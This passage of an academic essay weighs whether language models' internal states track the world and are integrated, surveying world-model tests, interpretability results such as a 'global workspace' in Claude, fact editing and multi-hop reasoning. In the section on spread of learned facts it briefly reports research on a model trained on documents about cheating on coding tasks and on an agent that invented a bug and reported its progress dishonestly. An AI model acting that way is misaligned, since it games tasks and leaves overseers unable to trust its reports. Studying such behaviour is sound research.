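| From passive into active | The answer stays the same | The answer changes |
| From reversed into passive | The answer changes | The answer stays the same |

Results that match the right-hand column are evidence for proximal content, and those that match the middle column are evidence for content beyond the tokens. The event doesn't have to be real, since the same sentences could appear in a novel.

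*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes a simpler swap in OLMo-2-13B. In one prompt, a linguist will see the student, and the model has to complete "the student will be seen by the". The researchers copied activations from this prompt into one about an actor, to see whether the answer became "linguist". The swap worked best at the first noun in early layers and at the final token in late layers. A swap that changes nothing may therefore have been made at the wrong layer or token. This experiment could not show whether the activations tracked the event or the wording, because the two prompts differed in both.

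Testing whether a model's state tracks the situation or the wording requires examining the state as well as the answers, because the two don't always match. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on five phrasings of an instruction to count repeated tokens. The correct answer was always 10, but the state before one late layer varied with the wording. It corresponded to 10 for two phrasings and to 8 for the other three. One phrasing with a state of 10 led to the answer 14, and one with a state of 8 led to the correct answer.

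*Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) describes a larger set of such prompts, built by Ceron and colleagues. It pairs political statements with paraphrases that keep the meaning and with small edits that reverse it. Larger models gave more consistent answers than smaller ones, but wording still affected their answers. Before concluding that a model tracks the situation, an investigator should also check that no simple feature of the text gives the same grouping. In the example above, the word "by" identifies every passive sentence.

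### Journeys that end at the same junction

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to a model's predictions with two measures. Both use worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. The first measure, compression, tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The second, distinction, tests whether the model identifies the continuations that are possible after one sequence but not the other when the two lead to different states.

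A map with three junctions shows how the measures work. One street runs east from A to B and another runs east from B to C. A one-way road runs west from C back to A, and every journey starts at A.

| Journey so far | Where it ends | The next two moves |
|---|---|---|
| East | B | East, west |
| East, east | C | West, east |
| East, east, west | A | East, east |
| East, east, west, east | B | East, west |

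Suppose a network remembers only the last move. After west it expects east, and after east it accepts either direction. It passes the compression test on the two journeys that end at B, because both end with a move east. But it also treats "east" and "east, east" alike, although the first ends at B and the second at C. A network that has memorised the first three moves and guesses afterwards makes the opposite mistake. It can tell "east" from "east, east", but it accepts west after the four-move journey to B and rejects it after the one-move journey to B.

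Checking only the next move can miss such mistakes. East is the only legal move from both A and B, so a network that confused these junctions would still get the next move right. The difference appears one move later, because a driver can go east twice from A but only once from B. Vafa and colleagues therefore collect the shortest continuations that are legal from one state and not from the other. For two different states, they calculate

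$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{true differences that the model recognises}}{\text{all true differences}}$$

They also measure precision, the share of the differences the model implies that are real. When two sequences lead to the same state, any difference the model implies is false, so the model scores 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both and 0 if it does not.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 junctions. Each set of directions gave the origin and destination, then the turns, such as "north" or "east". They trained one network only on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to street lengths, and a third on random walks.

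| Training journeys | Legal next turn | Junction read by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest routes with altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three networks seem to represent the taxi's position by the usual tests, but for half the states tested, even the random-walk network allowed different continuations after two journeys to the same place. The probe shows that this network's activations carried the taxi's position, and the compression score shows that its predictions also depended on the taxi's route.

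The weakness affected navigation when the experimenters replaced about one turn in ten with another legal turn, as if the driver had met a detour. The shortest-route network's share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 8 per cent, while the random-walk network still completed every journey.

The exact scores depend on how probable each turn must be for a continuation to count as accepted. In the main results, the model must give each turn a probability above 1 per cent. Lowering the threshold to one in a million raises the random-walk network's compression score to 0.99 but reduces its recall to 0.11, because it then accepts almost any continuation. The random-walk network had the best compression score of the three at every threshold that Vafa and colleagues tried.

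Li and colleagues trained two networks on Othello, and the measures gave them very different scores. The network trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, which supports the claim that it tracks the board. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27 on the same measures. When one move in ten was replaced at random, the first network produced valid games 97 per cent of the time and the second 5 per cent. Good players avoid many legal moves, so training on championship games may do little to teach a network where those moves lead.

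Vafa and colleagues also gave language models seating puzzles, where different sets of clues can leave the same arrangements possible. GPT-4, then a leading model, solved every puzzle that had a single solution but scored only 0.21 for compression. This means that for most pairs of equivalent sets of clues, it accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. Much stronger models have since appeared, so this result is mainly useful as an example of how to test a language model without access to its activations.

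### Learning a new task from a few examples

A network might track a situation well enough to predict text but not use that information for anything else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving a trained network a new task and a few examples. On the map with three junctions, they would assign each junction a random label, say 1 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. A network that learns that "east" has the label 0 should then give "east, east, west, east" the label 0 as well, because both journeys end at B. Vafa and colleagues repeat this with many random labellings and score how consistently the network gives the same state the same label and how well it tells different states apart.

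They first trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting suns. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to give the force on each planet, which Newton's law makes proportional to

$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where the masses are those of the planet and the sun and *r* is the distance between them. The network's forces for our solar system were poor, even though it had seen the true force at 1 per cent of the points. In a larger experiment, software searched for a formula that fitted the network's forces in five sets of solar systems. It found five different formulas, including one that did not mention distance. A simple method that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was not impossible.

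These results are evidence against the claim that the network had learned Newton's mechanics, but they don't show that its states were only about tokens. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses long before Newton explained them by a force, and the shape of an orbit is as much a fact about the planet as the force acting on it.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that a transformer can learn either description. They attribute part of the earlier failure to the tokens, because Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and the network started training with no information about which bins were close together. Even after training, a linear probe for position on the token embeddings reached an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues instead gave their networks continuous coordinates and varied how many earlier positions each network could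 use.

| Positions available | Probe for force (R²) | Probe for the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

A standard approximation helps explain this. If *a* is the planet's acceleration and Δ*t* is the time between observations, then

$$r_{\text{next}} \approx 2r_{\text{now}} - r_{\text{before}} + a\,(\Delta t)^2$$

The two known positions supply everything except the acceleration, which depends on the force. A network given 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Fitting an ellipse gave more accurate long-range predictions.

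The reply is incomplete because Liu and colleagues used linear probes rather than the adaptation test, and they gave the sun the same pull in every orbit, so their networks never had to allow for different masses. But their work shows why failing one test of a "world model" is weak evidence for proximal content, because the investigator may have tested for the wrong fact about the world.

In Othello, too, a network could pass the test just by tracking which moves had occurred, because random openings rarely lead to the same board unless they contain the same moves in a different order. To prevent this, Vafa and colleagues used 210 ten-move openings that all contained the same moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, no better than one without pre-training (0.71). It was worse at telling different boards apart, scoring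 0.62 against 0.84.

The pre-trained networks tended to group boards with the same legal next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one network further to report the board, the boards it reported often had discs in the wrong places but still had the correct legal moves. We would expect this if training selects for the distinctions that help with prediction, as Dalla Riva argues. But pre-training also raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent when the new task was to say which player had more discs. The most likely explanation is that the network had useful information about the board but did not generalise mainly from the whole position.

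### Program states that the text never shows

The sequences in the Othello and taxi experiments give every move but not the state the moves lead to. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses the same approach with computer programs. The programs move a robot around a grid of 64 squares with commands to go forward, turn or handle markers. For each program, the training text showed five pairs of grids, before and after the program ran, and then the program itself, but never the grids between commands.

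The network learned to write programs that turned each starting grid into the required final grid, and it succeeded 92.4 per cent of the time. Probes were trained to read from its activations, as it wrote, the robot's position and direction after each command and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. Mitchell's objection to the Othello probes applies here too, since the activations might store only the commands and the probe might learn to work out their effects.

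To test whether the activations held only a list of commands, Jin and Rinard kept the activations and changed what the commands meant. In one version, they swapped left and right turns. In another, they reassigned all the commands, so that "turn right" meant "go forward", for instance. They then calculated the robot's new path and trained new probes to read it from the old activations. If the activations held only a list of commands, the probes should learn the new meanings about as easily as the real ones.

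| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One extra layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two extra layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The scores combine the probe's percentage accuracy on the three facts about the robot. Exchanging left and right changes the scores only slightly, perhaps because the new path is usually a mirror image of the old one and is easy to work out from it. Reassigning all the commands lowers the scores by 6 to 12 points, which is the evidence that the activations fit the real meanings better. The largest probe's score of 82.3 is much weaker evidence on its own, since a probe of the same size reached 76.1 with meanings the network had never used.

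Early in training, when the network kept writing the same few programs, probes learned the exchanged meanings as well as the real ones. The gap between the two grew as the network got better at writing correct programs. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise just because the real meanings are easier to learn.

Jin and Rinard changed what the probe had to learn, not the activations, so their control doesn't show that the network uses the robot's position to choose the next command. The crossed design could help test whether it does. Three right turns leave the robot facing the same way as one left turn, while reversing the order of "turn right" and "go forward" can leave it in a different square. An investigator could compare the network's states within each pair, swap them and check whether the network still finishes the program correctly.

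### A hat in the wrong box

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines how models trained on ordinary text and code follow changes described in English. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with a question about what one box contains.

They trained probes on CodeLlama-13B's activations at the last token to test whether the model keeps a running record of the boxes. Probes for identifying the box each mentioned object was in scored below 30 per cent. Probes for whether an object was in the box named in the question scored close to 90 per cent, where chance was about 50. The model seems to collect the relevant facts only when the question arrives. This doesn't count against the model's states having content about the boxes, because people also sometimes work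 out where something is only when asked. But it means that an investigator who looks for the state too early will not find it.

The models' handling of removals is more troubling. Tang and colleagues found that a removal leaves a tag on the removed object's name, which makes the model less likely to mention it later. Erasing the tag at the object's name could bring the object back into the answer, but erasing the corresponding information at the box number did not. The tag therefore seems to mean something like "removed" rather than "removed from Box 2". The distinction made no difference in the original prompts because each object was in only one box. Tang and colleagues wrote new prompts in which it did matter and counted how often the model wrongly left the object out.

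| New situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hat from Box 0 when it is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove the pill from Box 0 when Box 3 also has one | 56% | 27% |
| Remove the peach, then put it in another box | 62% | 1% |

These prompts look much like the ones the models could answer, but in the situations they describe, the words "remove" and "hat" no longer determine whether the hat is in the box. The tag follows the wording, and it worked on the original prompts because of a regularity in how the experimenters wrote them. Erasing the tag restored the hat in about two thirds of CodeLlama's failures, so the tag was a cause of the mistakes.

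The larger model's 1 per cent in the last row shows that not every model has this fault. Tang and colleagues studied only models from 2023 and 2024, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that writes down the contents of the boxes after each instruction needs the tag less.

### Many routes through one channel

The earlier eye feature, which activates on several languages, smileys and code, suggests that very different strings can produce the same state. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a case that also includes images. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active when the model reads the bridge's name or a description such as "the coloured bridge in SF", in several languages, or receives a picture of the bridge. Its strongest activations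 occur only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations and gave it as the answer to a question about high-calorie food at McDonald's.

Researchers found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few directions from a very large set. This method can split one feature into several or pick up patterns the model doesn't use, so the result calls for some caution. The bridge's name also looks much the same in many languages, so descriptions that omit the name are better evidence than translations that include it.

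Dretske argued that a state with several routes to it is about what those routes have in common. Unlike sight and sound, descriptions given to a text-only model all arrive through one channel, as tokens. They can still count as different routes if they share no simple feature that explains the state. The magnets in Dretske's bacterium always respond to the same nearby condition, whereas "the coloured bridge in SF" and a Japanese description of the bridge may share no tokens. Similarly, everything a person sees comes through the eyes, yet we don't treat every retinal pattern as the same pattern.

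So different wordings can count as different routes to the same state, but their nearest common cause may not be the bridge. A snake's rattle and its appearance have no common cause closer to the rat than the snake itself. But two descriptions of the bridge can both come from what people believe about it, and those beliefs are closer to the model than the bridge is. By Dretske's reasoning, a state that many wordings produce is unlikely to be about any one wording, but it could still be about the writers' beliefs.

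A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge is more helpful than text because light from the bridge reaches the camera whatever the photographer believes. A feature that responds to both text and photographs is therefore better evidence of distal content than one that responds only to text, even in a hundred languages. But the model may have learned from captions which words go with the photographs, and the people who wrote those captions decided what counted as the Golden Gate Bridge.

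Similarities between separate image and text models are less informative than they seem. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which large models come to organise their activations in similar ways because they all approximate the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that the models could instead be converging on a statistical description of their training data. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who found that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity. When Gröger's group corrected for this, much of the reported convergence disappeared, although some similarity in local structure remained.

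### What is so and what texts say

A state can pass the crossed design and still track what people usually write rather than what is true. To tell these apart, an investigator needs cases where the common belief is false.

One test compares two versions of a story. In both, Ana leaves a letter in a desk and Ben moves it to a safe, but in one he does this "while she is out" and in the other "while she is watching". Ana knows the letter is in the safe only in the second version. A state that tracks the letter's location should be the same in both versions, while a state that tracks Ana's belief should differ. Swapping these states between the versions should change the answer to "Where will Ana look?" but not to "Where is the letter?" This would show that the model keeps the facts of a story apart from a character's beliefs, although the text still provides both.

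For claims about the real world, an investigator could train a probe for truth on sentences where popular opinion is right, then test it on common mistakes, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the probe classifies most of these mistakes as true, the state it reads probably tracks popular opinion. If it classifies them as false, the state does not track popular opinion, but it could still be tracking what careful writers say, since reference books and articles about common mistakes give the capital as Canberra.

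Almost any fact the investigator can check has this problem, because somebody has written it down. The best test would use facts that the training texts imply but never state, like the true position of the misplaced island. An experimenter could create such facts with artificial training data, by inventing 1,000 islands and an atlas that is right about 900 of them and 300 kilometres out for the other 100. Every text that gives an island's position would copy the atlas. For half of the misplaced islands, the data would also include voyage records calculated from the true positions.

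| Islands | A state that tracks the atlas | A state that tracks the true position |
|---|---|---|
| 900 that the atlas has right | True position | True position |
| 50 misplaced, without voyage records | Atlas position | Atlas position |
| 50 misplaced, with voyage records | Atlas position | True position |

Only the last row separates the two. In the middle row, the network has no evidence about the islands' true positions, so even a state that is about them would be wrong.

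A probe could give a misleading result in this experiment. The network has to predict both the copied atlas entries and the voyage times, so it would do best with one state for an island's atlas position and another for its true position. A probe trained on the 900 correctly placed islands might read either state, because the two positions are the same for those islands. To tell the states apart, the experimenter would have to edit them and see how the predictions change. Shifting the true position represented by the network 100 kilometres east should change the predicted voyage times from every port without changing the predicted atlas entry.

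A sceptic could still say that this state is about voyage times, not islands. To test this, the experimenter could add another kind of record, such as the height of the midday sun seen from each island, and train the network a little further. If the network came to use the same state to predict these records too, and editing the state changed both sets of predictions in ways that fit a single position, it would be hard to maintain that the state was only about voyage times.

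## Testing integration in language models

Four questions make the two halves of cognitive integration, wide use and openness to revision, measurable in a language model.

| Question | What the experimenter does | What an integrated state would show |
|---|---|---|
| Do many tasks draw on the state? | Changes the state once, then runs many tasks | Each answer changes in the way that fits the new state |
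| Does a change spread? | Gives the model a new fact | Answers about the fact's consequences change too |
| Can unrelated kinds of evidence revise it? | Supplies a kind of evidence that played no part in finding the state | The state moves in the direction the evidence supports |
| Does it combine with other states? | Asks a question that needs two facts learned separately | The model answers without having seen the facts together |

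Tests of integration can give different results for a model's activations and its weights. A model may use a fact flexibly once the fact is in its activations, yet store it in its weights in a way that lets only some questions bring it into the activations.

### A shared space inside Claude

The most detailed evidence that many tasks can draw on one state comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked in language models for a counterpart to the global workspace of neuroscience. According to workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work mostly in isolation, and information becomes available for speech, planning and reasoning when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026)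 contrasts such information with the brain activity that adjusts posture and breathing, most of which we can't observe in ourselves.

Gurnee and colleagues began with one property of the workspace, that people can put its contents into words, and then tested whether the states they found had the others. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps:

1. Calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream at one layer would change the final layer, at the same token and at later ones.
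2. Average these effects over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text.
3. Convert the average effect into a score for each token the model can produce.

Leaving out a rescaling step, this gives

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{scores} = W_U\,J_\ell\,h_\ell$$

where *ℓ* is the layer, *t′* is the token *t* or any later one, and *W*<sub>U</sub> is the table that turns the final layer into scores for tokens. Each token in the vocabulary now has a direction at each layer. Pushing the activations along the "France" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "France" at some point. The averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. The J-space is the set of activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can make up between them.

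To test how widely the model uses these directions, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the activation lay along "France" and how much along "China", then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The same swap made Claude Sonnet 4.5 give China's capital, language and continent in prompts that asked about France. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps made the intended answer the model's top answer, and 101 did so at double strength.

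The swaps often failed, mainly where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction, as with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may calculate with a different direction from the one it uses to say "seven".

In another experiment, some tasks did not depend on the swapped state at all. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space while the model read the question.

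| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the passage switches language partway | Yes | Yes |

The results were similar across eight passages. The model must therefore carry information about the language in at least two forms, one for answering questions about it and another for continuing text in it. Someone who knew only that the model succeeded at all five tasks might have concluded that it had a single, thoroughly integrated state.

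### Signatures of a workspace, and doubts about them

Gurnee and colleagues report five functional signatures. The model can report what is in the J-space, put a concept there when told to think about it, reason with the J-space's contents and use them in many operations, while routine processing mostly does not need the J-space. To test reporting, they divided the model's pattern for each concept into the part inside the J-space and the rest. The part inside accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the rest.

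Three other signatures are structural. The J-space has meaningful content only in the middle layers, from a little over a third of the way through the model to shortly before the output. Its capacity is limited, with about 25 directions active at once, and it never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the activations. Later components also respond to it strongly. At the peak, the next block of neurons amplified J-space directions about ten times as much as random ones.

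Gurnee and colleagues claim less than their paper's title might suggest. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and they don't claim to have found the separate processors or feedback loops that workspace theory attributes to the brain. They expect the lens to miss concepts that have no one-token name. A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" also doesn't show how the model connects the three. Nor have they explained what brings a state into the J-space. This is the largest gap for integration, because a theory of revision would have to explain how new evidence changes the J-space's contents.

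In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, outside experts invited by Anthropic raise several doubts (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop workspace theory, call the finding a landmark, but they think the paper has yet to fully demonstrate that information enters the model's workspace suddenly or not at all, as it does in the brain. Gurnee's group responded with an experiment that blended the names of two countries. Early layers followed the proportions of the blend, while the middle layers settled on one country or the other.

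Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, accept that some states are unusually accessible but are less sure that these states are integrated with one another. States useful for arithmetic and states useful for creative writing might become accessible through separate mechanisms and have little influence on each other. They also say that the J-space's wide influence may partly reflect how the lens works, since a search for directions that affect future words is likely to find influential ones. This seems to me a better objection to the amplification result than to the swaps, because even if the lens favors directions with large effects, nothing in its definition guarantees that swapping in "China" will produce the correct answer, "Beijing".

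Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, repeated the core experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with publicly available weights. His replication makes it much less likely that the main finding is specific to Claude. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, but he is not convinced by every detail of the paper's account of it.

A state can also be available for report without the model being able to introspect reliably. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted patterns for known concepts into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. Even at the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time. Sonnet 4.5 named the concept in most of Gurnee's trials, but the experimenters had started its answer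 with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to supply the concept.

### How far a changed fact spreads

Suppose an engineer edits a model's weights so that it gives Kraków as the capital of Poland. If the new fact is integrated, the model should also give Kraków as the capital of the country where Chopin was born, and it should still give the złoty as Poland's currency. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits, to test for such consequences. Models edited with the methods of the time often failed these tests. Stating the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights worked better. The same year, Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found that edited models could repeat their new facts but failed badly on questions that used one as an intermediate step.

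Research on how models recall facts suggests a reason. In Nanda's account, a model processing the name "Michael Jordan" retrieves much of its stored information about him at once, including basketball and Chicago, before it is clear which item will be needed. An edit that replaces "basketball" with "baseball" changes one of these items and may leave the others in place, so the model may represent Jordan as a baseball player while retaining other facts from his basketball career.

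However, a change to one fact need not spread to every related fact. If Poland moved its capital, its parliament might stay in Warsaw for years. A fair test needs consequences that must follow from the change. For example, if the model is told that someone has a different mother, it should also change that person's maternal grandparents.

*Believe It or Not* (2025), by Stewart Slocum and colleagues, is a more demanding follow-up that measures how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. It tests whether the fact affects answers several reasoning steps away, such as rough numerical estimates, and whether it survives the model's own scrutiny or a user's challenge. It also uses probes to compare the model's internal state for the fact with its states for facts it learned in ordinary training. Prompting and targeted weight edits implanted facts only shallowly. Training on many generated documents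 that take the fact for granted often worked much better, but facts that contradicted basic knowledge of the world stayed fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

Cohen's group found that prompts did well, while Slocum's group found that they did poorly. Both findings can be right, because a model may easily draw consequences from a statement in a prompt and just as easily give that statement up.

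The measure of depth can also mislead as a test of integration, because a state that survives every challenge might reflect either a deep belief or a failure to respond to evidence. An experimenter should therefore test the effects of pressure and evidence separately. Asking "Are you sure?" gives the model no reason to change its answer, whereas a satellite photograph of an empty sea gives it good reason to doubt that an island is there.

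What a model learns from documents can also reach the shared space. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained on invented documents about cheating on programming tasks. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared in its J-space when it began answering ordinary coding requests, before it had any practice at cheating.

They then tried to produce useful spread. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one, and tested it without interruptions. In 27 cases an agent had invented a software bug, and the model had to report on its progress. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-space directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but did not change the original model's score of 0.25. Training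 the model to say something in one situation therefore changed what it did in another, mostly through states that both situations share. On a second test of honesty, the same kind of removal reversed only part of the improvement.

### Combining facts without writing the steps down

To work out "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs", a model has to get from webs to spiders and from spiders to eight. If it writes "spider" first, it can use that word to find the answer, so the interesting test is whether it can answer without writing the intermediate step.

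Results from 2024 were mixed. Sohee Yang and colleagues removed questions whose first and last items were likely to have appeared together in the training text, since a model could answer those by association. The best models combined two learned facts about 80 per cent of the time when the unstated item linking the facts was a country, but only about 5 per cent of the time when it was a year. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans avoided the problem of association by training models on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts from separate documents, although they could combine an invented fact with one they had already learned.

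The order of the layers may be part of the explanation. If the model works out "spider" in layer 40 but looks up the number of legs in layer 30, the first result comes too late for the second step. Eden Biran and colleagues copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones and found that this often corrected wrong answers.

Newer models do better, and the J-space shows some of their intermediate results. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "spider" with "ant" in that space, Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer from 8 to 6. Over 50 two-step questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials for Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. For the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in progressively later layers of Opus 4.5.

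One alternative explanation is that the "ant" direction already contains a little of the answer "6". Gurnee's group compared swapping the link with swapping the answer directly, and found that swapping the link took effect earlier in the network. In some of Nanda's prompts on Qwen, the two swaps worked about equally well, but he still thinks the wider evidence rules out this explanation.

A language model trained on a fact may be able to recall it in only one direction. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could say what Hawthorne had composed, but not who had composed *Abyssal Melodies*, a failure known as the reversal curse. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent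 only 33 per cent of the time. Training on a statement with *A* before *B* rewards a higher *P*(*B* | *A*), but not a higher *P*(*A* | *B*). Models can reverse the statement when it is in the prompt. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues used matched data to compare learning from a prompt with learning from further training, and found that models usually generalised more flexibly from the prompt. The gap narrowed when the training data also included inferences that the model had drawn in a prompt. The reversal curse is therefore better evidence about how models store facts than about how they process them.

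A more hopeful result comes from training a model on information scattered across documents. In 2024 Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". No document said where the city was. One distance narrows its location to a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third to one. The trained model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Models did this unreliably, especially smaller ones.

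Training may have done this by linking the new name to the model's existing state for Paris. That would be a modest inference but good evidence of integration, because a link formed from distances alone would have connected the new name to all the model's information about Parisian food and French politics. Researchers could test whether the model can also build a new state from distances by training it on distances to an invented city in an empty stretch of sea.

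### Evidence of unrelated kinds

Far fewer experiments address revision. Jian Xie and colleagues reported in 2023 that models readily accepted a coherent passage that contradicted what they had learned, but favoured their earlier answer when the prompt contained evidence on both sides. These experiments varied the amount of evidence and which answer it supported, but not the kind of evidence.

The J-space experiments come closer to testing integration. In one, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations over prompts that implied the same thing, such as China, through different cues. They then replaced the J-space part of this pattern with that of another country, and the model's answer changed to match in 61 per cent of 90 questions. Swapping the rest of the pattern changed the answer in 28 per cent, which fell to 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space directions fixed.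 Different cues can therefore lead to the same state, which the model can use to answer questions. But the experiment did not test whether the model revises an existing state when it meets evidence against it, because each prompt implied a single answer from the start.

A direct test would need evidence that combines. Suppose a model has no idea whether an island lies east or west of a certain port. A record of the midday sun is four times as likely if the island lies to the west, and a voyage log is three times as likely. If the records are independent, the odds should multiply:

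$$\frac{P(\text{west} \mid \text{both})}{P(\text{east} \mid \text{both})} = 1 \times 4 \times 3 = 12$$

An experimenter would find the state using prompts about the sun, then test whether voyage logs also shift it and whether the two together shift it further than either alone. A model whose state follows only the last record would fail. If a model passed with several kinds of record that the experimenter had not used to find the state, that would be the best available evidence of isotropic revision.

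### Which standards for belief measure integration

Daniel Herrmann and Ben Levinstein proposed four standards that an internal state should meet before anyone calls it a belief.

| Standard | What it requires | What it shows about integration |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is usually right about things the model is in a position to know | Nothing directly |
| Coherence | The state fits the model's states for logically related statements | Some spread and combination |
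| Uniformity | The same kind of state works across different subjects | A common format, which would make wide use easier |
| Use | The model's outputs depend on the state | At least one use |

Tests of coherence come closest to testing integration. If a probe gives a probability of 0.9 to "Lisbon is west of Madrid" and 0.6 to its denial, the probabilities are incoherent because they should sum to 1. But some researchers train their probes to make such pairs sum to 1, and then coherent probabilities are little evidence about the model itself.

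A state could meet the uniformity standard even if only one component reads it. The use standard measures integration only when an experimenter repeats the test over many tasks. None of the four standards tests whether an unfamiliar kind of evidence could change the state, so a model could meet them all with a fixed store of accurate, consistent and useful facts.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Levinstein and Simon Goldstein also consider Fodor's requirement that internal states interact in the patterns of ordinary reasoning. This requirement is closer to combination. They argue that language models meet it, but find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

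### One implanted fact in four tasks

A language model that succeeds at several tasks requiring the same fact may be using one internal state or several copies of that fact. To see how far behaviour alone can separate these possibilities, suppose researchers implant a false position for each of 200 islands and set four tasks that depend on each island's position.

| Task | Islands for which the answer fits the implanted position |
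|---|---|
| State the position | 160 |
| Name the nearest port | 140 |
| Give the local time | 120 |
| Estimate a voyage | 100 |
| All four | 84 |

If success at one task had no connection with success at another, the expected number of islands with four successes would be

$$200 \times 0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 33.6$$

If all four tasks used the same state and nothing else went wrong, the total could reach 100, the score on the hardest task. The 84 islands in the example are much closer to this limit.

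But the model may simply have learned some islands better than others. Suppose that 100 of the islands appeared in many documents and 100 in only a few. The success rates on the four tasks are 100, 95, 90 and 85 per cent for the first hundred, and 60, 45, 30 and 15 per cent for the others. These rates give exactly the totals in the table. With four unconnected copies of each fact, we would then expect

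$$100 \times 0.727 + 100 \times 0.012 \approx 74$$

islands with four successes. Most of the apparent evidence for a shared state has gone. Like Rupert's measure, joint success shows that things work together without showing that they are connected.

An intervention can show whether the model has separate copies of an island's position or one shared state. The researchers could find the state that the model uses to give the position, change it to place the island 300 kilometres further west, and repeat all four tasks. The model's answers about the port, the time and the voyage should change to match the new position if the state is shared, but only the stated position should change if there are separate copies. Running the tasks on real islands would also help, because a model that can't estimate voyages for those will fail on the implanted ones however well it has integrated their positions.

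The Spanish passage suggests that real models will often fall between these extremes, using one state for several tasks and another mechanism for the rest. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that such parallel mechanisms show that any understanding models have is radically different from ours.

### Links in the prompt and contents in the text

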